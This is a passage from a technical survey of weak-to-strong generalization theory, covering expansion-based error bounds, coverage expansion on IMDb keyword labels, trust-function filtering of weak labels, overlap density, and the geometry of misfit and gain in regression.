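| Simple bound, $m+\alpha(1-1.5c)$ | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Tighter bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| True error, worst of five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

On negative reviews, the simple bound is $0.12 + 0.11(1-1.272) \approx 0.09$, below the rule's error. The paper reports 0.05 from the tighter version, where $c'$ is 0.862 and the bound is $0.040/0.810$. The student did correct the rule here. On positive reviews, both versions give 0.37, above the rule's 0.33, so neither guarantees an improvement, and the worst student was slightly less accurate than the rule. The average student was 69.1% accurate and the rule 67.1%, but the standard deviation between runs was 4.6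 points, so this gain could easily be chance.

The identity $e = m+\alpha-2\alpha b$ roughly shows what happened in each class, if one assumes that the worst misfit and the worst error came from the same run. On negative reviews the student corrected about 86% of the rule's mistakes and changed few of its correct labels. On positive reviews it still corrected about 40% of the mistakes, which raised accuracy by about 13 points, but it also misclassified reviews that the rule had right, which lowered accuracy by about 15 points. So the student failed on positive reviews mainly because it classified them poorly in general, at least after training on labels of which a third were wrong, and not because it imitated the rule.

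The student whose input is only the set of words in a review matched the rule's accuracy exactly on both classes. The theorem allows this because the student is not robust, since replacing a single word changes its answer. If the probe's expansion on negative reviews really is 0.848, then a probe that copied the rule on those reviews would have to be non-robust on more than 29% of the labelled reviews.

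The second decimals in these results are unreliable. The paper gives the student's average accuracy on labelled negative reviews as 95.5%, an error of 0.045, which doesn't quite fit with a worst-run error of 0.04. The samples are also small. Labelled negative reviews make up about 1,000 of the 25,000 examples, and the rule mislabels only about 100 of them.

### Earlier bounds on the same problem

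The bound $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ that Lang and colleagues apply to their keyword example comes from work by Fu and colleagues in 2020 on combining several rough labelling rules. It compares the truth at each input with the best guess that anyone could make from the rule's output alone. If the rule is wrong on a share $\alpha$ of each class, that guess gives the true label probability $1-\alpha$ where the rule is right and $\alpha$ where it is wrong. Adding up the differences over both labels gives $2\alpha$ at a well-labelled example and $2(1-\alpha)$ at a mislabelled one. Weighted by how common the two are, the total is

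$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 2\alpha + \alpha\cdot 2(1-\alpha) = 4\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

This is 0.39 for $\alpha=0.11$ and 0.88 for $\alpha=0.33$, and it exceeds $\alpha$ whenever $\alpha < 3/4$. A 2016 analysis by Ratner and colleagues assumes that, once the weak label is known, the input gives no further information about the true label. If that were so, training a student would be pointless.

The result most similar to the expansion theorem comes from work on self-training, in which a model learns from labels that a previous model predicted. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) define neighbours through data augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring an image. Two inputs are neighbours if some augmented version of one is close to some augmented version of the other. Their expansion condition requires small sets within a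 class to have neighbourhoods at least $c$ times as large as the sets. They also assume that inputs from different classes are rarely neighbours.

As Lang and colleagues restate it, the theorem requires the supervisor to be wrong on less than a third of every class and $c$ to be above 3. It applies to a student that minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the weak labels and the share of inputs at which it is not robust. If inputs from different classes are never neighbours, the student's error is at most $2/(c-1)$ times the supervisor's. With $c=5$, the student makes at most half as many mistakes as the supervisor.

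A student can correct its supervisor's mistakes when the mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 examples, and these have 300 correctly labelled neighbours. A robust student gives neighbouring examples the same label, so if it copies all 200 mistakes, it also gets the 300 neighbours wrong and disagrees with 300 weak labels. A student that gets everything right disagrees with only 200, so training that requires robustness favours the correct answers. With fewer than 200 such neighbours, copying the mistakes would fit the weak labels better.

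Lang and colleagues argue in the other direction, from the correctly labelled examples that the student gets right to their mislabelled neighbours. Their version has no outnumbering requirement and needs only a positive $c$. It also applies to any student that fits the weak labels reasonably well, not just one that minimizes a special loss. This matters because plain fine-tuning has no robustness term, and because the loss in Wei and colleagues' theorem contains $c$, which would have to be known before training.

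The two directions of expansion can lead to different conclusions on the same data. In Lang and colleagues' notation, the self-training theorem requires expansion from mislabelled to well-labelled reviews above $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. They measured 0.17 on negative reviews, where the threshold is 0.12, and 0.32 on positive reviews, where it is 0.49, so the theorem doesn't apply to the positive reviews. Their own theorem does apply to the positive reviews, but its error bound there is higher than the rule's error.

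Wei and colleagues also illustrate why a finite dataset can't reveal expansion by itself, using images from BigGAN, a network that can generate an unlimited number of them. When they searched everything BigGAN can generate, they found correctly classified neighbours close to typical misclassified images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. These are selected examples and don't measure $c$, but they explain why the IMDb test had to create its neighbours.

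### Students that are robust only on average

Full robustness is a strict requirement. A probe fails it at a review if it labels even one of the review's 100 paraphrases differently from the review itself. Strong students also usually get no adversarial training, yet they improve on their supervisors. Lang and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to students that are robust on average.

A student is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if it gives a different label to at most a share $\eta$ of $x$'s neighbours. If the student gives different labels to a random pair of neighbours with probability $\gamma$, at most a share $\gamma/\eta$ of inputs fail this test. For $\gamma = 1\%$ and $\eta = 5\%$, at most 20% of inputs fail. The theorem holds as before with this looser test in place of strict robustness.

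Allowing the student to be only $\eta$-robust requires a stronger expansion condition. Such a student may treat some neighbours as exceptions, and these could be exactly the mislabelled ones. Robust expansion therefore requires that enough mislabelled neighbours remain after deleting a share $\eta$ of the total connection weight, even when the deleted connections are chosen to remove as many of these neighbours as possible.

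Suppose mislabelled examples make up 10% of every neighbourhood and connect evenly to the well-labelled ones. With $\eta = 5\%$, the opponent can remove half of the mislabelled neighbours, and an expansion of 1 falls to 0.5. With $\eta = 10\%$, it falls to 0. So $\eta$ has to be smaller than the share of mislabelled neighbours, and the student's average inconsistency $\gamma$ has to be smaller than $\eta$, or $\gamma/\eta$ is too large to be useful.

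This is harder to satisfy in a case like IMDb, where the neighbourhoods also contain reviews that the rule left unlabelled. Mislabelled negative reviews are less than 1% of all negative reviews. If paraphrases resembled negative reviews in general, $\eta$ would have to be below 1%. Lang and colleagues measured only ordinary expansion, so their experiment doesn't show whether the stronger condition holds.

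### Objections to the test

The bounds in the IMDb table assume a fully robust student. Lang and colleagues left the non-robust share $\nu$ out of the calculation because they aimed to show that expansion exists. On negative reviews, each 10 points of $\nu$ would add about 2.8 points to the simple bound and 2.3 to the tighter one. The simple bound stays below the rule's error only while $\nu$ is under about 7%, and the tighter one while it is under about 26%. Even the tighter bound therefore requires a linear probe to label all paraphrases of a review the same way for about three quarters of reviews, and whether it does is an open question.

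The margin is smaller on positive reviews, where the theorem allows a combined share of disagreement and non-robustness of 0.2905 and the misfit alone is 0.29. Almost any non-robustness would put the student outside the theorem's conditions, although the tighter version of the theorem allows more.

The analyst chooses the neighbourhood, and the theorem holds for any choice. If every input is its own only neighbour, all students are robust and $c$ is zero. If all inputs of a class are neighbours, $c$ is 1, but only a student that gives the whole class one label is robust. Useful neighbourhoods lie in between, and the theory doesn't specify which to use. This freedom does limited harm, because widening the neighbourhood to raise $c$ also makes robustness harder to achieve. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak model's answer into each prompt as the asker's opinion. If a question's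 neighbours are rewordings that keep the opinion, they all share its weak label, and $c$ is zero. If they include the same question with the opposite opinion, $c$ is high, but a student that repeats the opinion is not robust anywhere. Neither choice yields a guarantee for that student, which is consistent with the experiment, where it gained almost nothing.

A measured $c$ can overestimate the true value if the search misses the worst set. The five students trained on largely the same reviews and must have been rather alike, so a different probe might well have a much smaller ratio. However, the proof uses expansion only for the student whose error it bounds, so checking the five students is enough to bound their errors. The claim that no probe could copy the rule and stay robust requires expansion to hold for the whole class of probes.

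Checking only the trained students makes the measurement nearly the same as the result it is meant to explain. If a student correctly labels the well-labelled rewrite of a mislabelled review, and is robust enough to give both the same label, it has already corrected the mistake. A high ratio for that student therefore does little more than restate its success. The explanation rests mainly on the student's robustness, which nobody measured.

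Lang and colleagues also prove that expansion estimated from a sample is unlikely to exceed the true value by much more than $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ measures the complexity of the family of sets and $n$ is the number of mislabelled examples. For linear probes on SentenceBERT's 768 dimensions, $V$ is probably in the hundreds, while $n$ is roughly 100 mislabelled negative reviews. The allowed error is then larger than 1, but $c$ can't exceed 1. With enough data, the theorem could rule out a large overestimate, but this dataset was too small.

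Measuring $c$ requires true labels to identify which weak labels are wrong, and the misfit is available only after training. A developer can therefore use expansion to explain why a student improved, but can't yet use it to predict whether the student of an untested supervisor will improve. The evidence that $c$ tracks correction is also weak, because it comes from one task with two keywords and two classes, and the class with the higher $c$ also had far fewer mistakes. Sets of weak labels with the same error rate $\alpha$, like those that Burns and colleagues made, would separate the effect of $c$ from that of the error rate, because only $c$ would vary.

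## Coverage expansion to examples the supervisor did not label

The keyword rule in the IMDb experiment labels only 6% of the reviews. A linear probe trained on those labels alone correctly classifies 81.8% of all test reviews on average, compared with 89.4% for the same probe trained on true labels. Most of the reviews that the keyword-trained probe gets right contain neither "incredible" nor "horrible". Lang and colleagues call this effect coverage expansion and call the inputs on which the supervisor abstains the uncovered set.

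Label noise does not describe the uncovered reviews, because a flip probability compares an observed label with the true one, and these reviews have no observed label. Their labels are also not missing at random, since the rule skips every review without a keyword and labels nearly every review with one. If the rule had skipped 94% of reviews at random, the labelled ones would be a representative sample, and a student that did well on them would do equally well on the rest.

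Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by how much more common that kind of example is in the target population than in the sample. This works only if every kind of example sometimes appears in training. Reviews with neither keyword never appear there, so no finite weight can make up for their absence. Any guarantee for these reviews must rely on their resemblance to labelled ones.

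### The bound for unlabelled examples

The second main theorem of Lang and colleagues, Theorem 4.2, uses the same ingredients as their bound for labelled examples. For one true class, let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate on the examples it labels and $m$ the student's misfit on them. Let $e_T$ be the student's true error on the uncovered examples, and $\nu_T$ the share of them at which it is not robust. Then

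$$e_T \;\le\; \Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\Big)\nu_T + \max\Big(q,\; \frac{m-c\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}\Big),$$

provided that $m+\nu_T < c\,(1-q-\alpha)$ and that two kinds of expansion hold. The uncovered examples that the student gets wrong must have enough well-labelled neighbours, and the uncovered examples that it gets right must have enough mislabelled neighbours.

The first requirement matters because a robust student that is wrong on an uncovered review is also wrong on its labelled neighbours, and training penalizes those mistakes if the neighbours' labels are correct. The second, less intuitive requirement is a connection to incorrectly labelled reviews. It is needed because the misfit also counts cases where the student corrects the supervisor, and those disagreements are not errors.

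Suppose a class has 1,000 labelled examples, 200 of them mislabelled, and $c=1$ and $q=0$. If a fully robust student is wrong on 10% of the uncovered examples, it must be wrong on at least 10% of the 800 well-labelled ones, so it disagrees with at least 80 of their labels. It is right on the other 90% of the uncovered examples, so it must also be right on at least 90% of the 200 mislabelled ones, which adds at least 180 disagreements. Its misfit is therefore at least 26%. Because this lower bound rises with the uncovered error, a misfit of 26% guarantees an uncovered error of at most 10%.

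Without the second requirement, the student's own mistakes could make up the whole misfit. Lang and colleagues prove a looser theorem for that case, in which the last fraction becomes $m/(c(1-\alpha))$. The same misfit of 26% then guarantees only that the error is below 32.5%.

The condition on $m+\nu_T$ excludes students that are wrong on almost all the uncovered examples, because the set of examples such a student gets right could be too small for expansion to apply. In the numerical example, a robust student that was wrong on every uncovered example would have a misfit of at least 80%, which the condition rules out.

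### Co-training and the need for high coverage

Missing labels do no harm in a version of Blum and Mitchell's co-training example where the supervisor either labels a web page from its links or abstains, and the student reads only the page's words. Lang and colleagues treat pages with the same words as neighbours, so every student gives neighbours the same label and is therefore fully robust.

Take all the uncovered pages of one class that the student gets wrong. Whether a page belongs to this set depends only on its words. Links and words are independent given the class, so pages with those words are exactly as common among the well-labelled pages as among the uncovered ones. The same holds for the mislabelled pages, and for sets of any size. Therefore $c=1$ and $q=0$, and the theorem becomes

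$$e_T \;\le\; \frac{m-\alpha}{1-2\alpha},$$

which is also the co-training bound for labelled pages. The supervisor's abstentions depend on something the student doesn't see, so from the student's side they are as good as random.

Earlier bounds are loose when the supervisor abstains. In the keyword example, the bound by Fu and colleagues counts every uncovered review as an error, although guessing would get half of them right, so with 6% coverage the bound is at least 94%.

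The self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues assumes that the supervisor labels every example. Lang and colleagues adapt it by counting each abstention as a mistake. The theorem requires mistakes to make up less than a third of each class, so the supervisor must label more than two thirds of each class even if all its labels are correct. If 11% of its labels in a class are wrong, as for the negative reviews, it must label more than 75% of that class.

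### Reviews without either keyword

In 2024, Lang and colleagues measured both kinds of expansion on the uncovered IMDb reviews. They again used paraphrases without either keyword, this time as uncovered neighbours of the labelled reviews. They compared the student's answers on these paraphrases with its answers on ordinary uncovered reviews. The table also includes a row for their looser theorem, applied to the same measurements.

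| | Negative reviews (class 0) | Positive reviews (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to well-labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to mislabelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Misfit, worst of five runs | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Looser bound, well-labelled neighbours only | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Bound using both kinds of neighbour | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| True error, worst of five runs | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The bounds in the fifth row come from a version of Theorem 4.2 that allows the two expansion values to differ. A student can get one class entirely right by always predicting it, so checking whether the student beats guessing requires adding the error rates for both classes. For a student that ignored the review, they would add up to 100%. The bounds add up to 70% and the true errors to 45%, so the student does better than guessing on reviews it had no labels for. The looser bounds add up to more than 100%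 and can't guarantee this, so the guarantee depends on the connection to mislabelled reviews.

The bound on negative reviews is fragile because expansion to well-labelled reviews is only 0.16. This means that the student made far fewer mistakes on rewrites of well-labelled reviews than on uncovered reviews in general, and its mistakes are mostly far from any labelled review. The denominator of the bound is therefore only about 0.035, and a change of one percentage point in the misfit would move the bound to about 6% or 64%. Like the bounds for labelled reviews, this one assumes a fully robust student. The theorem's condition fails if the student is non-robust on more than about 2% of uncovered negative reviews, compared with about 21% for positive reviews.

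The student whose input is only the set of words in a review shows what happens without robustness. It labelled every uncovered review negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. It had fitted the weak labels using only the two trigger words, so it had no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither. The same kind of student reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, so the set of words carries enough information to do much better.

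### Discarding doubtful labels

A language model supervisor can answer every question instead of abstaining, and the people training the student then decide which answers to use. If they discard the doubtful ones, they deliberately leave some examples uncovered to reduce label noise.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 examples and gets 200 wrong, 160 of them among the 500 on which it is least confident. Discarding those 500 labels reduces the label error rate from 20% to 8% and coverage from 100% to 50%. A student that copied the remaining labels exactly would beat its supervisor on the full set only if it got fewer than 160 of the other 500 examples wrong, without having seen labels for them.

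Whether the student can generalize to the discarded examples depends on how they relate to the kept ones. If a filter removed examples at random with respect to what the student sees, as in co-training, it would only make the dataset smaller. But a supervisor is usually unsure about entire types of examples, such as long proofs or unusual openings. Discarding those lowers $\alpha$, and may also lower $c$ because some of the removed examples were the closest labelled neighbours of other examples.

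### Trust functions

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, treat weak-to-strong generalization mainly as a matter of choosing which weak labels to keep. A trust function estimates the probability that each label is correct. Theirs is a small neural network that takes as input the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. The idea is that these activations may show that an answer is wrong even when the supervisor states it confidently.

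The method works in four steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a source dataset that has true labels, and each answer counts as correct or incorrect.
2. The trust function learns to predict correctness from the activations.
3. The supervisor labels a different, unlabelled pool of questions, and the trust function scores each answer.
4. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers only.

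The experiments cover general knowledge, mathematics and chess, using models from two open families, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then filtered labels for five other multiple-choice datasets. For mathematics, it was trained on one set of competition problems and filtered answers to a harder set, and the test was the AIME, an American school competition. For chess, it was trained on one part of a collection of Lichess puzzles and filtered labels for another part. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for some of the widest gaps between supervisor and student.

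| Task and models | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo 2, 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
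| Chess, OLMo 2, 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On the knowledge tasks, students trained on trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels in five of eight pairings, significantly better in one and worse in two. On chess, they were better in four of eight, indistinguishable in one and worse in three. In mathematics, they achieved 89% to 92% of the gain from true labels, and half of the comparisons showed no significant difference. The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than the paper's term "near-lossless" suggests, because a small real gap can go undetected.

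Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy. Recovery is the stricter measure on the knowledge tasks, where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would already have a PGR of 0.78 before training. It is more lenient on chess, where every student starts at zero accuracy and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student has a recovery of 76% but a PGR of only 0.5.

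The comparison with true labels also leaves out part of the loss from filtering, because the students trained on true labels got the same number of examples as the filtered students. Someone with true labels for the whole pool would have no reason to discard most of them, so the strong ceiling may be higher than the last column shows.

How much a filter discards can be seen in a separate experiment, in which Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose the cut-off from a small labelled sample of the target data. They required an upper confidence limit on the error rate of the kept labels to stay below 10%. For a cut-off $\theta$, the limit is

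$$U(\theta) = \hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}},$$

where $\hat r(\theta)$ is the error rate among the $n(\theta)$ sampled labels that score above the cut-off, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With 500 such labels and a 5% risk, the second term is about 5.5 points, so the measured error rate would have to be below 4.5%. In the experiment, the rule chose a cut-off of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the pool. The actual error rate stayed under 10%, but the student would get no label for five examples out of six. The formula also treats the cut-off as fixed in advance. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best weakens the guarantee.

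In chess, where each puzzle has a difficulty rating, the trust function tended to keep easier puzzles and discard harder ones. To test whether this easier mix explained the gains, Uzunoğlu and colleagues sampled unfiltered weak labels with the same spread of difficulty as the puzzles the function kept. Compared with a random sample, this raised accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter student but lowered it from 38.1% to 35.9% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Training on fewer hard puzzles apparently hurt the larger student, but it still improved under the trust function because the cleaner labels more than made up for that.

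The selection of puzzles also explains most of the cases where weak labels beat true ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the largest student scored 43.6%, close to its 44.1% with the weak labels. With true labels on randomly chosen puzzles, it scored 39.9%. About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the official solution, and a chess engine often rated those moves higher than the official ones.

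A trained student can supervise the next model. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters through intermediate models, with filtering at each stage, raised chess accuracy to 48.2%, compared with 44.1% in a single step. The same chain without filtering reached 39.1%.

The method did worst on chess with the OLMo 2 models, where students of 7 and 13 billion parameters scored more than 11 points below students trained on true labels. The trust function transferred well between datasets of the same format but worse between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess, so part of what it learns is specific to the task. The method also requires a labelled source dataset, so it needs more supervision than plain weak-to-strong training. This is a problem for superhuman work, the case that motivated the research, because people who can't judge such work would have no labelled examples of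 it. They would have to rely on a trust function learned on easier work, which might not apply.

Its advantage over simpler filters also varies. One such filter shows the supervisor five worked examples, then keeps the labels to which the supervisor assigns the highest probability. On the knowledge tasks, the largest Qwen3 student reached 86.5% with this filter, 0.6 points less than with the full method. For the largest OLMo 2 student, the difference was 3 points.

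### Examples with both easy and hard cues

Filtering works best if the kept examples can teach the student about the discarded ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) propose a reason why they sometimes can. They divide the cues in an input into easy ones, which both models can use, and hard ones, which only the strong model can use. An input can contain either kind or both. Overlap points are inputs that contain both, and the overlap density is the share of inputs that are overlap points.

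Overlap points contain both easy and hard cues, and the supervisor labels them well because it can rely on the easy ones. The student gets the hard cues alongside mostly correct labels and can learn what they mean. It can then classify inputs that contain only hard cues, on which the supervisor is little better than guessing. For example, a negative review might say both that a film was "horrible" and that the reviewer checked the time every ten minutes. A keyword rule uses only the word "horrible", but a student trained on its labels for such reviews can learn that checking the time is also a bad sign and recognize it in reviews without a keyword.

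Shin and colleagues turn this into a bound by applying the expansion argument between two specific groups, the well-labelled overlap points and the mislabelled hard-only points. For one class, let $\varepsilon_2$ be the supervisor's error rate on hard-only points, and $e_H$ and $m_H$ the student's true error and misfit there. Then

$$e_H \;\le\; m_H + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1 - d - \nu),$$

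where $d$ is the share of well-labelled overlap points on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and $\nu$ is the share of them at which it is not robust. The bound requires the student to fit the weak labels on overlap points reasonably well. If the supervisor is guessing on hard-only points, so that $\varepsilon_2=0.5$, and $c=0.8$ and $d=\nu=0$, a student that gets all of them right has a misfit of 0.5 and a guaranteed error of at most 20%.

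The overlap density doesn't appear in this formula, but it matters because the student can learn the hard cues only from overlap points. How well it can learn them depends on the number of these points rather than the size of the whole dataset.

Overlap points alone are not enough for coverage expansion. Most IMDb reviews that contain a keyword presumably express their opinion in other ways too, so nearly all the labelled reviews are overlap points. Yet the student that was given only individual words learned nothing beyond the keywords. The student must also learn to base its answers on the hard cues at least as readily as on the easy ones, a condition that the robustness term $\nu$ represents in the bound.

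Shin and colleagues found support for this mechanism in a simulation where the supervisor had no access to the hard features. They started with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and added overlap points five at a time. The student's largest gains over the supervisor came on hard-only test points. On easy-only points, the student was initially less accurate than the supervisor because of the wrong labels on hard-only examples, but it caught up as overlap points were added.

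Real inputs aren't marked with the cues they contain, so Shin and colleagues had to estimate which ones were overlap points. They counted an input as hard-only if the supervisor's confidence in it was low. Among the rest, they counted as overlap points those whose representations were similar to that of some hard-only input. They tested this on 19 language datasets, with a half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as supervisor and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B as student, and on nine datasets labelled by combined rules. Accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlap points in the student's training data. The student could do worse than its supervisor when overlap points were few or badly identified, and it approached the strong ceiling when there were many.

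Part of that increase may simply come from cleaner labels. By construction, the supervisor is confident about every detected overlap point, whereas the points they replace include the hard-only ones, whose labels are close to guesses. Noisy-label theory would predict an improvement from this difference alone. The simulation separates the two effects better than the real datasets do, because it shows where the gains occur.

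A filter based on reliability keeps easy-only points and overlap points, since the supervisor is right on both. A filter that favours the very easiest examples may discard the overlap points along with the errors. Shin and colleagues instead suggest choosing which sources to collect data from. Their algorithm samples from several sources, estimates the overlap density of each, and draws more from the most promising ones. On two language datasets, each divided into a source with 90% overlap points and one with 10%, it produced better students than sampling the sources at random. They do not expect this improvement on every dataset, because a dataset may contain few overlap points or the detection may be too noisy to find them.

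## Mistakes that the student cannot represent

If a student can't represent its supervisor exactly, some misfit remains no matter how many weak labels it trains on, and the upper bound from noisy-label theory no longer applies. For regression with squared error, simple geometry shows what happens to such a student.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) worked out the basic result in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They describe a pretrained model as a fixed map from inputs to features, and fine-tuning as the choice of a simple function of those features, such as a weighted sum. A strong model has better features than a weak one, but fine-tuning can still reach only a limited set of functions, which may not include the supervisor's.

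### Why misfit counts towards the gain

Let $y(x)$ be the true number for an input $x$, $\tilde y(x)$ the supervisor's prediction and $f(x)$ the student's. We measure the size of a function by its mean square, $\|h\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[h(X)^2]$, and write $\langle h,k\rangle$ for $\mathbb{E}[h(X)k(X)]$. Two functions are orthogonal if this average product is zero. With unlimited weak labels, training yields the function in the student's class that is closest to $\tilde y$, and the misfit is the squared distance between them, $\|f-\tilde y\|^2$.

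The theorem has two conditions. The class must be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and it must contain the truth. The supervisor can be any function at all. Then

$$\|f-y\|^2 \;\le\; \|\tilde y-y\|^2 - \|f-\tilde y\|^2,$$

so the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

To prove it, split the supervisor's error at the student:

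$$\|\tilde y-y\|^2 = \|f-\tilde y\|^2 + \|f-y\|^2 + 2\langle y-f,\; f-\tilde y\rangle.$$

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. Move the student a small step $t$ towards the truth, to $f+t(y-f)$. This function is in the class, because the class is convex and contains both $f$ and $y$. Its distance from the weak labels is

$$\|f-\tilde y\|^2 + 2t\langle y-f,\; f-\tilde y\rangle + t^2\|y-f\|^2.$$

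Since $f$ is the member of the class closest to $\tilde y$, this can't be less than $\|f-\tilde y\|^2$. For very small $t$ the $t^2$ term is negligible, so the product in the middle term must be at least zero.

If the class is a subspace, we can also move the student away from the truth without leaving the class. The same argument then shows that the product is at most zero, so it is zero and the inequality becomes an equality. Weighted sums of a fixed set of features form a subspace, so the gain equals the misfit for a linear probe.

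Misfit lowers the bound on the student's error here, whereas it raises the bound in noisy-label theory. The earlier inequality holds for any classifier, so it has to allow for the possibility that every disagreement with the supervisor is a new mistake. Here the student is the best fit to the weak labels among the functions it can represent, and the true function is one of them. A step from the student towards the truth therefore can't bring it closer to the weak labels, because the student is already the best fit.

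### A worked example

Suppose the task is to estimate the prices of flats, in tens of thousands of pounds above or below the average. Each flat is large ($u=1$) or small ($u=-1$), and its advertisement has professional photographs ($v=1$) or amateur ones ($v=-1$). All four combinations are equally common, so $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal, and the mean square of $au+bv$ is $a^2+b^2$. The true price is $5u$. The student has a feature for size but none for photographs.

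| Supervisor's estimate | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's estimate | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6u+2v$ | 5 | 4 | $6u$ | 1 |
| $7u+v$ | 5 | 1 | $7u$ | 4 |
| $5.5u+3v$ | 9.25 | 9 | $5.5u$ | 0.25 |

The first supervisor overrates both size and photographs. It values large flats at 8 or 4, depending on the photographs. The student has to give all large flats the same price, so it learns the average, 6. Averaging removes the mistake about photographs but leaves the full mistake about size, which is the transmitted error.

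The first two supervisors are equally accurate, but one student's error is four times the other's. The third supervisor is the least accurate but produces the best student, because nearly all of its error concerns photographs. Li and Cai prove that when several supervisors are combined, the weights that minimize the error of the combined labels can make the student's avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger than the weights that are best for the student. In their simulations of groups of supervisors, the rank correlation between supervisor accuracy and student quality was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. They leave open how often the two rankings disagree in practice.

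### A truth that is partly out of reach

The truth is rarely entirely inside the student's class, which is one reason that even models trained on true labels make mistakes.

For a student whose class is a subspace, split the truth and the supervisor's error $h=\tilde y-y$ into a part inside the subspace and a part orthogonal to it. Li and Cai show that

$$\|f-y\|^2 = \|y_{\text{out}}\|^2 + \|h_{\text{in}}\|^2, \qquad \text{gain} = \|h_{\text{out}}\|^2 - \|y_{\text{out}}\|^2.$$

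The term $\|y_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is the error that the student would have even with unlimited true labels, and $\|h_{\text{in}}\|^2$ is the transmitted error. The student therefore gains only if the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than the part of the truth that it can't express.

Suppose photographs do carry some information about a flat, and the true price is $5u+v$. The student still has only the size feature.

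| Supervisor's estimate | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6u+3v$ | 5 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| $6u-v$ | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $7u+2v$ | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| $5u+v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Misfit no longer measures the gain. The first two students gain equally, but one has nine times the misfit of the other. In the last row, the supervisor is perfect and the student's misfit is entirely a loss. The general relation is

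$$\text{gain} = \|q\|^2 - 2\langle y, q\rangle,$$

where $q=\tilde y-f$ is the part of the weak labels that the student discards. If $q$ has nothing to do with the truth, the gain equals the misfit. If $q$ is entirely true, the gain is minus the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by adding correction terms. If the best function in the class has an error of $\varepsilon$, and the student trains on $n$ weak labels, the bound on its error grows by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and terms that shrink like $n^{-1/4}$. Some correction is necessary because the supervisor's error minus the misfit is −4 in the first row of the table, and a squared error cannot be negative. The corrected bound is loose. Halving the terms that depend on $n$ takes 16 times as many labels, and the constants are unspecified.

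### Experiments on gain and misfit

To test the theorem, Charikar and colleagues generated artificial data with a randomly initialized five-layer network, whose outputs served as the ideal features. Each of 100 tasks was a random linear function of these features. The weak model had two layers and the strong model had eight, and both had learned their features from ten other tasks. On each task, the student's gain almost exactly matched its misfit, even when the strong model's features only approximated the ideal ones.

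They then swapped the roles, so that the eight-layer network labelled data for the two-layer one. The misfit now matched the student's loss of accuracy, as the last row of the table above shows. The same reversal happened without a swap when they cut the data for learning features from ten tasks of 2,000 examples each to five tasks of 250. The smaller network then learned better features than the larger one, and using it to supervise the larger network made the predictions worse. A large misfit is therefore evidence of improvement only if we already know that the student's features suit the task better than the supervisor's.

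The more realistic tests used three small datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility. The strong model was a 12-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models) pretrained for a long time on molecules, and the weak models were two-layer transformers of different widths with very little pretraining. Gain again tracked misfit closely.

These results suggested that, among students trained by different supervisors, one should choose the student with the smallest value of supervisor error minus misfit. On Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fats, this rule picked the best of eight students, and its ranking of all eight matched the true one except for three swaps between neighbours. The predicted errors were too low, at 0.90 against a measured 1.07 for the best student, presumably because the student could not quite represent the true function.

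The rule is less useful than it looks because computing the supervisor's error requires true labels, and anyone who has those can measure each student's error directly. On Lipop, the rule also picked the student of the widest weak model, which would have been a natural choice anyway.

### How a supervisor comes to err outside the student's features

One explanation for why a weak model makes mistakes that a strong one can't represent is that the weak model needs more features to do the same task. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. A strong model might recognize the logo, which takes few features, while a weak model relies on many details of the car's design. The number of features that a model effectively uses for the task is its intrinsic dimension.

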